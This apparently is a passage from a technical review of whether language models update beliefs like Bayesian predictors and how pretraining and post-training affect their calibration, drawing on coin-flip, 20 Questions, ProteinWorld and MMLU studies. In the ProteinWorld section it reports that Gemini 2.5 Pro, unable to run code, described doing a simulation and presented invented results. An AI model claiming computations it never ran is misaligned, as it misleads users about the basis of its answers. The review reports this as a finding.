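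A model's stated probabilities can also agree with Bayes' rule trivially. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeated psychology experiments with GPT-4o and Claude, and found that the models' stated posteriors largely matched those implied by their own priors and likelihoods, as people's had. But in one of the experiments, 99.0% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 95.6% of Claude's were infinite, because the models assigned the evidence zero probability under one hypothesis. Bayes' rule then requires a posterior of 100% whatever the prior, so any answer close to 100% counts as agreement.

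*LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways for a model to incorporate evidence by measuring the information processing gap, which it defines as the deviation from a Bayesian update. According to Filbry and colleagues, the paper calculated this gap as the KL divergence between the model's posterior and the product of its own priors and likelihoods, over four fixed hypotheses. Some ways of incorporating evidence gave nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a learned heuristic. Whether a model passes such a test can therefore depend on how the tester obtains the model's probabilities.

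The heuristic updates often performed better on tasks than exact Bayesian ones. This can happen if the model's likelihoods are wrong, as Chen and colleagues conclude. For example, suppose a model's probabilities make a medical result 99 times as likely in a sick patient as in a healthy one, when it is really nine times as likely. Starting from even odds, the correct answer is 90%. Exact updating on the model's own numbers gives 99%, while a heuristic that moves the log odds only half as far gives 91%. Making the model more coherent would therefore make its answer worse. The small updates in the base models could be useful for the same reason, though the BCC results do not show whether they are.

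### Coherence over long interactions

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tested whether updating stays coherent as evidence accumulates over a game. Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B played a repeated game in which each player chose action A or B. The opponent had one of two types, and the prompt gave each type's probability of choosing each action. The models also played The Chameleon, a word game in which one player has a hidden identity, and a form of poker.

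In the repeated game, the correct update depends only on the opponent's latest action. If one type chooses A 70% of the time and the other 40%, each A should raise the log odds of the first type by log(0.7 / 0.4), or 0.56, whether it comes in round 2 or round 20. The researchers compared this with the actual change in the model's log odds. They took the likelihoods from the game's rules, whereas the original BCC used the model's own estimates.

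They obtained the probabilities both by asking the model and by training a probe, a simple statistical model that predicts the opponent's type from the language model's internal activity. In early rounds, the updates read by the probe were closer to Bayesian than the stated ones, but both became less coherent as the games went on. The BCC of the probe's readings fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 of the repeated game and by turn 3 of the other two games. For Llama in the repeated game, the slope started at about 1 and later fell below it, so the model began to react too weakly to new evidence.

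A probe picks up whatever information best predicts the right answer, but the model may not use that information when choosing its words. Sobotka and colleagues checked whether it does by changing the model's internal activity along the direction the probe had found. In the repeated game, this moved the model's choices towards the intended behaviour in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. The decay in coherence is therefore only indirect evidence about the model's output distribution.

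Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, also studied poker. They compared 1,084 probabilities stated by Llama 3.1 70B with a baseline that used only the cards and with a posterior that also used the opponent's actions. The model's answers were closer to the baseline, which suggests it underused the opponent's actions, but the two distances differed by only 0.014 on a scale with a maximum of at most 1. The posterior also depends on what one assumes about the opponent's strategy.

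### Coin flips with an exact answer

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) compared the token scores of small open models with exact posteriors for coins. They first used 50 prompts such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", and every model favoured heads. An ideal text predictor might do the same if people write "heads" more often than "tails".

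The models' response to a stated bias is harder to justify. The researchers told the models what percentage of flips landed on heads, then asked for the next flip. Whatever the percentage, base models generally gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, especially when the stated chance of heads was 0% or 100%.

Example flips worked better than descriptions. As few as three flips in the prompt brought the models' predictions noticeably closer to the true bias, although Llama 3.1 8B did not reach it even with 100. Larger Pythia models did no better than smaller ones, and the 12-billion-parameter version often did worse. In the tests by Imran and colleagues, however, larger Pythia models had higher BCCs. This difference fits the suggestion that the BCC partly measures knowledge about the world, since predicting coin flips requires almost none.

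Gupta and colleagues then tracked the models' predictions over 100 coin flips in which the chance of heads dropped from 75% to 25% halfway through. Ordinary Bayesian updating for a coin with a fixed bias did not fit the predictions well. A version that gives flips less weight as they get older fitted better. After each flip, it multiplies the running counts of heads and tails by a factor γ, then adds one to the count for the latest result. A γ of 1 gives ordinary Bayesian updating.

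The discount has a large effect because the total count settles at 1 / (1 − γ) over a long sequence. The prediction is then based on the equivalent of that many flips, and the latest flip alone has a weight of 1 − γ.

| Model | Best-fitting γ | Effective number of flips | Weight of the latest flip (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 0.33 | 1.5 | 67 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 2.0 | 51 |
| Gemma 2 2B, instruction-tuned | 0.31 | 1.4 | 69 |
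| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 8.4 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.47 | 1.9 | 53 |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 8.2 | 12 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 3.2 | 31 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.91 | 11.2 | 9 |

A Bayesian with a uniform prior over a coin's fixed bias gives the fiftieth flip a weight of about 2% when predicting the next one. The instruction-tuned Llama gave the latest flip a weight of about 53%, so after a long run of tails, a single head would raise the model's probability of heads from almost zero to more than half.

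For most of the models, the fitted discounts contradict Gupta and colleagues' conclusion that the models broadly follow Bayesian updating and that most of their errors come from poor priors. A poor prior, such as an initial preference for heads, matters little after 50 flips, but these models keep giving heavy weight to recent flips throughout the sequence. A Bayesian who allowed the coin's bias to change would also discount old flips, but a memory of two flips would make sense only if the bias changed every few flips. Instruction tuning lowered γ for Gemma and Llama but raised it for Mistral.

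### Twenty questions and invented proteins

Filbry and colleagues tested newer models on longer chains of evidence. In their version of 20 Questions, a model tries to identify one of 40 animals by asking yes-or-no questions. It keeps a list of candidate animals and judges how well each fits all the answers so far. The researchers separately obtained the model's probability of each answer for each animal, then multiplied these to calculate the posterior the model should have had.

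For example, suppose the animal must be an otter or a beaver, and the model assigns the three answers so far probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 for an otter and 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9 for a beaver. The products are 0.648 and 0.243, so the posterior is 73% for the otter and 27% for the beaver. A model that instead rated their overall fit at 0.9 and 0.6 would give 60% and 40%, a KL divergence of 0.035 nats from that posterior. This checks the model against its own likelihoods, so it can pass even if those likelihoods are inaccurate.

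The second task, ProteinWorld, has a correct answer that can be calculated independently of the model. Each of its five invented worlds contains eight kinds of protein with made-up names and eight numerical attributes. The prompt gives the prior, the distribution of every attribute for every protein, and the results of the experiments so far, and the model has to state a probability for each protein. In the simple version, each experiment reveals one attribute exactly, so the posterior follows from a standard formula.

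In a smaller example with four proteins, an experiment returns a value of −1.47. The formula gives this result a probability density of 0.354 for Xylocorein, 0.012 for Nebulase, and almost zero for the other two. The prior is uniform, so the exact posterior is 96.7% for Xylocorein and 3.3% for Nebulase. Without reasoning, Gemma 4 31B gave 64.3% and 35.7%. It ranked the proteins correctly, but its odds were less than 2 to 1 when the correct odds were 29 to 1.

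Filbry and colleagues ran both tasks on five open models without reasoning, and every model's updates diverged substantially from Bayes' rule after a few experiments or questions. To measure the practical effect, they let an exact Bayesian program choose its own experiments or questions, then compared the final probabilities that the program and the models gave to the right answer. Each model's probability was at least 30 percentage points lower than the program's on both tasks, and the weaker models' probabilities were close to 0% on 20 Questions.

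Three of the models could also reason at length before answering. When they did, their posteriors on the simple version of ProteinWorld were nearly exact, however many experiments they had seen. In the four-protein example, Gemma 4 31B wrote out the formula for each protein and got 96.7% and 3.3%. Most of the remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes or answers cut short when the model reached its reasoning limit. The models often used thousands of tokens to recheck a correct answer.

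On 20 Questions, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions when it reasoned. Some of the improvement over models without reasoning may come from the change in method, because the researchers used token scores for those models and stated numbers for models that reasoned. The ProteinWorld comparison used stated numbers throughout, so it gives better evidence that reasoning itself helps.

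In the hard version of ProteinWorld, the attributes depend on one another in complicated ways, and no simple formula gives the posterior. A program can estimate it by Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many random values for the attributes and averages the probability of the experimental results. Filbry and colleagues gave this version to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table shows its answers on an example with four proteins after two experiments.

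| Protein | Reference posterior | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |

With reasoning only, Gemini noted that it needed a simulation. It had no way to run one, but it described doing so and reported invented results. The KL divergence of its answer from the reference was about 1.1 nats, far worse than the score of about 0.04 nats for giving each protein a probability of 25%, which requires no analysis. Gemma 4 31B noted that it could not run code and used rough approximations instead.

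When the prompt told Gemini not to simulate, it also approximated, and it assigned zero probability to two proteins that together had a probability of 42%. Later evidence could not raise their probabilities, because Bayes' rule keeps a probability of zero at zero. Once Gemini could run code, it wrote a correct simulation with a million samples per protein, and its answer differed from the reference by only about 0.001 nats.

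### Computing a posterior and sampling from one

Gemma's exact answer of 96.7% shows that it can apply Bayes' rule to a problem described in its prompt. The posterior-sampler idealization concerns the probabilities with which a model produces its own text. After the model has written out the calculation, it may write "0.967" with probability close to 1, and that probability is about what to write next rather than about proteins.

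If a tester asks which protein it is, someone sampling from the posterior over proteins would answer Xylocorein in 96.7% of runs and Nebulase in 3.3%. A model that calculates the posterior and gives its best answer would say Xylocorein every time. The hypotheses in ProteinWorld are kinds of protein, while those in the idealization are the sources that could have written the text. An ideal text predictor might also say Xylocorein every time, if every plausible writer of the answer would do so.

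Conversely, an ideal text predictor could state wrong posteriors. Suppose 30% of the people who might answer the flu question ignore how common flu is and say 80%, while the rest correctly say 63%. An ideal predictor that samples its answers would then write "80%" in 30% of its runs. A test of stated probabilities would count each of these answers as a violation of Bayes' rule, even though the predictor matched the distribution of people's answers exactly.

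More accurate stated posteriors are weak evidence that a model samples from a posterior over sources, because a system that chose its words for their effects would also benefit from calculating accurate probabilities. This also applies when the improvement comes from training. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, for example, describes fine-tuning a model to perform probabilistic updates. Token probabilities for ordinary continuations are more relevant, because the model's text is sampled from them. The tests that used them found that base models updated weakly and that many of the small models shown coin flips gave far too much weight to the latest flip.

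The Bayesian calculation can also take place outside the model. BED-LLM, an earlier system for 20 Questions, uses a language model only to estimate how likely each answer is for each animal, while a separate program maintains the probabilities and chooses the questions. Filbry and colleagues found that recent reasoning models identified the animals about as well without this program, by following a similar procedure in their own reasoning. If a program also used a random number to pick an animal according to the calculated posterior, the combined system would sample from that posterior even if the model's own token probabilities were far from Bayesian.

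## Calibration of pretrained models

Calibration compares a model's probabilities with outcomes, so measuring it requires only a set of questions with known answers. Checks against Bayes' rule instead compare the probabilities with each other or with a calculated posterior. For short answers, calibration is the test on which pretrained models do best.

### Bins, diagrams and calibration error

The tester records the model's confidence in each answer and whether the answer was right. The tester then sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The table shows invented results for 100 questions.

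| Average confidence (%) | Answers | Correct | Accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| 60 | 30 | 18 | 60 | 0 |
| 90 | 50 | 40 | 80 | 10 |

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence, with one point per bin. The points of a calibrated model lie on the diagonal. Here the 90% bin falls below it, which indicates overconfidence, and the 40% bin lies above it, which indicates underconfidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

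ECE = 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.07

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that the ECE depends on the choice of bins. If all 100 answers went into one bin, the average confidence would be 71% and the accuracy 68%, so the ECE would fall to 0.03. Small bins can inflate the ECE. A perfectly calibrated predictor that gives 50% confidence to 20 answers will show an average gap of about 9 points between confidence and accuracy by chance alone.

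### Why calibration is weaker than Bayesian prediction

A Bayesian predictor with the right prior is calibrated, but so are some predictors that ignore almost all the evidence. In the earlier flu example, 30% of patients had flu. A predictor that gives every patient a 30% chance of flu has an ECE of zero, and so does a Bayesian who checks for a fever and gives patients with one a 63% chance and the rest about 10%.

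The predictor that always gives 30% has a log loss of 0.61 nats, compared with 0.45 for the Bayesian. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0), is also higher, at 0.21 compared with 0.14. A predictor's excess log loss over the Bayesian is the sum of the loss from miscalibration and the loss from ignoring evidence. A calibration test measures only the loss from miscalibration, which is zero here.

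Like the tests of stated posteriors, a calibration test can penalize an ideal text predictor for reproducing people's mistakes. This is less of a problem when the preceding text makes a correct answer likely, as in an exam with an answer key.

### Multiple-choice questions

*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020), an early study, found that question-answering models such as T5 were accurate but not well calibrated.

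Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found much better calibration in pretrained models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They gave each model questions with lettered options and measured the probability it assigned to each letter. The larger models were well calibrated across the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, and on several other sets of questions. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. Across the BIG-Bench tasks, it did not noticeably correlate with accuracy.

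The question format mattered a great deal. If a model can't see the options, it may divide its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", although both are right. Replacing one option with "none of the above" also made accuracy and calibration significantly worse. If the new option made the question harder, an ideal predictor would be less accurate, but it would stay calibrated unless its prior was wrong for such questions.

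Kadavath and colleagues also had models propose an answer and then give the probability that it was true. These probabilities were well calibrated when the prompt contained examples, but less so without them. Models trained further on human feedback at first seemed miscalibrated on multiple-choice questions, but adjusting the temperature largely corrected this on several tests.

Developers now publish little about calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in reports on recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, although OpenAI's GPT-4 report had included some. Newer evidence about pretrained models therefore comes mostly from models with public weights.

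### Grouping answers by meaning

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to questions without listed options. The same answer to such a question can be worded in different ways, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", so no single token probability gives the model's confidence in it.

The researchers sampled 50 replies to each question at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A program extracted the final answer from each reply and grouped answers with the same meaning, using a second language model where simple text matching would not work. The model's semantic confidence is the share of replies in the largest group. If 35 of the 50 replies give Paris as the answer, its semantic confidence is 70%. The model is semantically calibrated if the largest group's answer is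 right for 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%, and likewise at every other level.

This method measures the probabilities with which the model produces answers, not percentages that it states.

### Calibration and easy corrections

Nakkiran and colleagues explain why pretraining might produce this kind of calibration. Suppose a model's semantic confidence is 70% on a set of questions, but its most common answer is right for only 60% of them. A simple correction that reduces the probability of every reply that gives the most common answer, whenever the confidence is 70%, would lower the model's loss.

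For a confidence of v and an accuracy of a, let the correction multiply the probability of each reply in the largest group by e^τ, then rescale all the probabilities to sum to one. The expected log loss changes by

log(1 − v + v × e^τ) − τ × a

At τ = 0, the slope of this expression is v − a, so a small negative τ lowers the loss if confidence exceeds accuracy, and a small positive τ lowers it if accuracy exceeds confidence. If the two are equal, the slope is zero, and no value of τ lowers the loss because the curve is convex. In the example, the best correction multiplies the group's probability by 0.64 before rescaling, which lowers the confidence to 60% and reduces the loss by 0.023 nats per answer.

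A model is locally loss-optimal for a family of corrections if none of them would lower its loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in its top answer exactly when it is locally loss-optimal for a corresponding family of corrections. They also prove that, approximately, a small calibration error corresponds to a small possible reduction in loss. Training therefore puts little pressure on a model to remove small errors, since a two-point gap between confidence and accuracy at 70% confidence raises the loss by only about 0.001 nats per answer.

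The rest of the explanation is a conjecture, which assumes that pretraining has already made every correction the network could easily learn. Nakkiran and colleagues cite a weaker theorem, which shows that the best network in a class already includes the corrections that somewhat smaller networks can represent. The assumption also has to hold for each type of question in the test, not just on average over the training text.

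The corrections must also be easy to make one token at a time. Let g be the probability that the reply will end up in the largest group if a particular token comes next. The correction multiplies that token's probability by

1 + (e^τ − 1) × g

and then rescales. In the 70% example, a first token that guarantees a Paris answer is multiplied by 0.64, and one that rules it out is multiplied by 1. Starting with "The" leaves the chance of Paris at 70%, so it is multiplied by 0.75. The total before rescaling is also 0.75, so the probability of "The" does not change.

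To apply this correction, the network has to predict where its reply is heading. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small addition to the network could make the correction if g were available, but they do not prove that training would find it. Training may not find a computation that a network could perform. For example, Dalal and colleagues' network learned to decode a header but not to combine decoding with addition.

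The conjecture predicts that a base model will be calibrated when it can easily predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing, even if it cannot identify the right answer. Reasoning step by step should therefore harm calibration, because the final answer is hard to predict until the reasoning is finished. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after training on rewards, since that training does not minimize log loss on text.

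### Results across models and answer styles

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 experiments on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The mathematics problems came from GSM8K, at grade-school level, and OpenMathInstruct-2, mostly at competition level. The factual questions came from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Every prompt included five examples in one of three styles: a short answer, a full sentence or, for mathematics only, step-by-step reasoning (chain of thought).

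Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered briefly or in a sentence. The table gives a smoothed version of expected calibration error (ECE) for three Qwen3 models on OpenMathInstruct-2.

| Version and answer style | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, short | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| Base, sentence | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.024 |
| Base, chain of thought | 0.230 | 0.203 | 0.202 |
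| Instruct, short | 0.941 | 0.947 | 0.951 |
| Instruct, sentence | 0.490 | 0.507 | 0.504 |
| Instruct, chain of thought | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.154 |

The errors near 0.95 need caution because they require almost total confidence and hardly any right answers, which could happen if the program extracted the same piece of formatting from every reply. Nakkiran and colleagues note that Qwen models sometimes began reasoning when asked for a short answer, and they excluded replies that were too long. Many instruct models were also overconfident in other settings, so the pattern does not depend on these figures alone.

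Among three related Mistral 7B models, the base model and a version fine-tuned to imitate example replies were better calibrated than a version trained further with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO raises the probability of preferred replies relative to rejected ones. The result fits the theory that minimizing log loss encourages calibration, because imitation training minimizes log loss and DPO does not.

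The small errors for short answers and sentences are less exact than they look. With the amount of smoothing used, a score of 0.02 guarantees only that the model is within about 0.07 of some perfectly calibrated predictor. The test also covers only the most common answer. A model can be right to give that answer 70% and still be badly wrong about how to divide the remaining 30% among the others. Nakkiran and colleagues do not expect calibration over all the possible answers, because the model would have to learn too many corrections. A posterior sampler whose prior matched the world would be calibrated over all of them.

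Chain of thought made base models underconfident on both mathematics datasets. On GSM8K, the most common final answer was nearly always right, but many replies gave other answers. An error rate of 5% per step would have this effect. About 60% of ten-step replies would be free of errors, and the wrong answers would scatter over many values. The most common answer would then always be right but have a confidence of only 60%, which is a calibration error of 0.40.

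Even so, reasoning could bring the model closer to ideal prediction. In that example, the model gives the correct answer a probability of 60% after reasoning, for a log loss of 0.51 nats. Suppose that without reasoning it gives its top answer a probability of 20%, and that answer is right 20% of the time. When that answer is wrong, it gives the correct one 4%. Its calibration error would be zero, but its log loss would be about 2.9 nats.

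Nakkiran and colleagues also tested their explanation more directly by training small add-ons to Qwen2.5 models to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of the model's own final answers on GSM8K. Where these predictions were accurate, the original model tended to be well calibrated. This supports their explanation, but the test has only 15 data points from one model family. Most of the badly calibrated ones involve chain of thought, so some other effect of long reasoning could produce the same pattern.

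Unlike calibration in the 2022 multiple-choice results, semantic calibration in base models depended little on size or accuracy. Even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated. A small model can be calibrated by assigning low confidence to most of its answers, which is another reason not to treat good calibration as evidence of an accurate posterior.

### Entropy drift in long text

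Few errors can accumulate in a short answer. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen et al., 2019) tested longer text by comparing a model's average log loss on human text with its entropy rate, which is its average log loss on text it generated. The two would be equal if the model matched the distribution of human text exactly.

Braverman and colleagues found that the entropy rate of the models they tested rose well above the log loss as generation continued. They report both as perplexities, the exponentials of the averages, which can be read as the effective number of choices for the next word. GPT-2's perplexity was 23.7 on human text but 61.2 on its own long generations, a difference of 0.95 nats per word. A transformer trained on news text drifted less, from 28.1 to 34.7. They also proved that even a small average KL divergence can allow large drift.

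This drift shows that the model's distribution differs from that of human text, but it does not violate coherence, since a coherent distribution over strings can become less predictable as a text gets longer. Nearly Bayesian updating could make the drift worse. Suppose careful writers use an odd word once in 1,000 words, careless writers use one every 50 words, and the prior probability that the writer is careless is 10%. A single odd word raises that probability to 69%. If the model produces odd words slightly too often, its own mistakes will raise the probability it assigns to a careless writer, and it will then produce more odd words.

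Increasing model size has not solved the problem for prose. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, tested base models from four families, with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters. The models continued encyclopedia articles, stories and computer programs for up to 1,024 tokens. Their entropy rose as they generated text, while their log loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly.

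The gap between entropy and log loss shrank roughly as a power of model size. For the newer families, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, the exponent was about −0.13 on the two prose datasets and −0.35 on code. At those rates, a model a hundred times as large would have a gap about 45% smaller on prose and 80% smaller on code. In the older families, the gap on prose barely changed with size.

Cao and colleagues suggest that generating a rare token leads the model to make errors in the text that follows. Their simplified theory assumes this happens whenever the model generates a token that appeared only once in its training data of m tokens. If the frequency of the i-th most common token is proportional to 1/i^α, the probability of generating such a token falls as m^(1/α − 1). This decline is slow for prose, where α is close to 1, and faster for code, where α is about 1.5.

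The theory's fit to the data is suggestive at best. There were only three datasets, and α was 0.918 for the encyclopedia articles. The formula assumes an infinite vocabulary, whose frequencies can sum to one only if α is above 1. With α at 0.918, the formula predicts that drift gets worse with more data.

Developers reduce drift by lowering the temperature or by instruction tuning. Cao and colleagues found that both made generated text more stable by lowering entropy, but increased the log loss on human text. They prove that a method can remove the drift without raising the log loss if another model can accurately predict how much entropy each possible next token will lead to. The method takes too much computation to use as described.

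### Chances stated in the prompt

A prompt can also specify the correct probabilities. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) described a bag containing 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones and had models predict the colour of a marble drawn blindly. GPT-4o gave red a probability of 99.7%, when the correct figure was about 50%. The KL divergence is about 2.2 nats, which is a very large error.

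An ideal text predictor would allow for the possibility that an author telling a story might not choose colours in proportion to the marbles, but instruction-tuned models like GPT-4o were instructed to match the numbers. Other errors depended on the order of the options, with GPT-4o-mini often choosing the first and Llama 3.1 8B the second, whatever the numbers were.

The evidence about base models is weaker. In the marble problems, the eight base models assigned the two colours a combined probability of only 30% to 54%, because the sentence could continue in other ways. Lovering and colleagues therefore focused on instruction-tuned models, which assigned more probability to the listed options but often put too much of it on one. However, base models assigned 82% to 96% of their probability to valid answers when asked to pick a random whole number from a range.

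The later coin tests by Gupta and colleagues showed the failure in base models more directly, because the stated chance of heads had little effect on the models' predictions.

A model can fail in these ways and still have good semantic calibration. Its training text contains many trivia questions followed by correct answers, so errors in its confidence on such questions raise its loss. But the text probably contains few descriptions of random draws in which the outcomes match the stated chances.

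### Subgroups and unusual contexts

Averaging over a dataset can hide opposite errors in different subgroups. For example, a model might give all its answers to history questions a confidence of 80%. If it is right 90% of the time on American history and 70% on Albanian history, with equally many questions on each, its ECE is zero even though its confidence is off by ten percentage points on each subject.

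The theory from Nakkiran and colleagues also predicts calibration within each of two subgroups if the model can easily predict its own answers and tell which subgroup a question belongs to. This is plausible for American and Albanian history, but less so for a subgroup defined by a subtle feature of the wording. Nakkiran and colleagues measured calibration separately on four datasets, which are easy to tell apart.

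The theory applies only to questions that resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues write that they would not be surprised to see miscalibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Kadavath and colleagues had found good calibration on it, but with lettered answer options. In a separate experiment, they trained models to predict their own ability to answer a question, and these predictions were often poorly calibrated on types of task missing from that training.

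Rare contexts have as little effect on the overall expected calibration error (ECE) as they do on the training loss. If a model is perfectly calibrated on 99% of questions and off by 60 percentage points on the rest, its ECE is at most 0.006.

Log loss and confidence in the top answer can both fail to reveal errors in low-probability outputs, even in common contexts. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that standard calibration metrics miss actions that models take with very low probability. If a continuation should have a probability of one in a million and a model gives it one in a thousand, the extra log loss is only about 0.001 nats, and the confidence in the top answer changes by at most a tenth of a percentage point. Over a million samples, the model would produce it about a thousand times instead of once.

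## What fine-tuning does to calibration

Most people use language models that have gone through post-training. Developers first train the base model to imitate example replies. They then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, a scoring system rates them, and training makes high-scoring replies more probable. Unlike pretraining, reinforcement learning does not minimize log loss.

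### From GPT-4 to current models

The best-known measurement comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On a subset of MMLU, a large set of four-option exam questions, OpenAI compared the probabilities the model gave to the options with how often those options were right. The expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.007 in the pretrained model to 0.074 after post-training. However, the same training greatly improved accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

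Overconfidence varied a lot between models around 2023. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that, on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4 answers with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, compared with only 55% for GPT-3.5 answers with a similar probability.

The developers' reports on newer models that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed give no such figures, so the best current ones come from outside researchers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open models on MMLU, comparing the base model with a plain prompt, the post-trained model with the same prompt, and the post-trained model with its chat template, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns. The table gives the ECE.

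| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, post-training raised the calibration error from 0.062 to 0.193, and adding the chat template raised it to 0.220. Post-training therefore accounts for about five sixths of the increase. Accuracy also rose, from 68% to 72% with post-training and to 73% with the template. The researchers did not test base models with a chat template, so they could not check whether the template also harms calibration without post-training.

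These errors look much larger than GPT-4's, probably in part because they were calculated differently. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe scoring all four options, as OpenAI did, but their results fit a calculation that uses only the chosen option. With the chat template, Gemma 3 4B has an accuracy of 58% and a Brier score of 0.416, which is too high to be an average over four options at that accuracy. The model appears to have given almost 100% to every answer it chose. A model that gave exactly 100% and was right 58% of the time would have an ECE of 0.42 over the chosen answers but only 0.21 over all the options.

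### How a reward changes the probabilities

Developers usually don't maximize the reward alone. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. Let π₀(y) be the starting model's probability for a reply y, π(y) the trained model's probability, and r(y) the reward. The quantity to maximize is

Σ π(y) r(y) − β × KL(π, π₀)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best π, define

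π\*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective leaves

β log Z − β × KL(π, π\*)

The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π\*. The optimum is therefore π\*, the starting distribution reweighted by the exponential of the reward.

Suppose the starting model gives answer A a probability of 0.6 and answer B 0.4, and A's reward is higher by 1. With β = 0.5, training raises the odds of A from 1.5 to 1.5 × e², or about 11, so the trained model gives A 0.92 and B 0.08. This shift does not depend on whether A is true. If the starting model was calibrated, A is still right in 60% of such cases, so the trained model is overconfident by 32 percentage points. Its expected log loss is 0.38 nats higher than the starting model's.

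Rewarding only correct answers also makes the model overconfident. Suppose a grader gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the model cannot tell the cases where A is right from those where B is right. A earns 0.6 on average and B earns 0.4. With β = 0.1, this gap of 0.2 again multiplies the odds of A over B by e², so the model gives A a probability of 0.92.

The same reasoning explains why training on preferences can harm calibration more than imitation does, as Nakkiran and colleagues found for three related Mistral models. But imitation can also harm calibration. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning can cause overconfidence because of how its data interact with the model's existing knowledge, a problem that *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) also addresses.

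### What the reward is evidence of

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the optimum as a Bayesian posterior. The starting model is the prior, exp(r(y) / β) acts as the likelihood, and training approximates the posterior. On this view the penalty is essential, because without it the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

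The interpretation is most convincing when the rule is strict. Suppose a developer wants a model that never swears but otherwise writes as before. The target distribution gives zero probability to every text with a swear word and rescales the rest, so two clean answers with probabilities in the ratio 6 to 4 keep that ratio. This is ordinary conditioning, and a program could get the same distribution by sampling from the starting model and discarding any text that contains a swear word.

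For a graded reward, Korbak and colleagues say that the evidence is the assumption that the model is optimal according to the reward. If a judge approved each reply y with a probability proportional to exp(r(y) / β), the trained model's distribution would be the starting model's distribution over approved replies. In the example, 0.92 is the correct probability that an approved reply is A. It is also the probability that A is true only if the judge's approval carries exactly that much information about the truth.

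β also determines how strong this evidence is. Reward models usually learn from people's choices between two replies, on a scale where a gap of 1 means that a rater is expected to prefer the better-scoring reply 73% of the time. This is close to the 72% agreement between annotators in one study that Korbak and colleagues cite. If raters favoured the true answer 73% of the time, one rater's preference for A would justify raising its probability from 0.6 to 0.80. Setting β to 0.5 squares the likelihood ratio, as if two independent raters had agreed, and gives 0.92. Setting it to 0.1 would be like having ten such raters agree. If the raters preferred A only because it was longer, the probability that A is true should stay at 0.6.

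Post-training of this kind can therefore be Bayesian in form and still ruin calibration. It also changes the sources the model averages over. A base model averages over the possible writers of the text so far, while the trained model also conditions on approval by a hypothetical judge.

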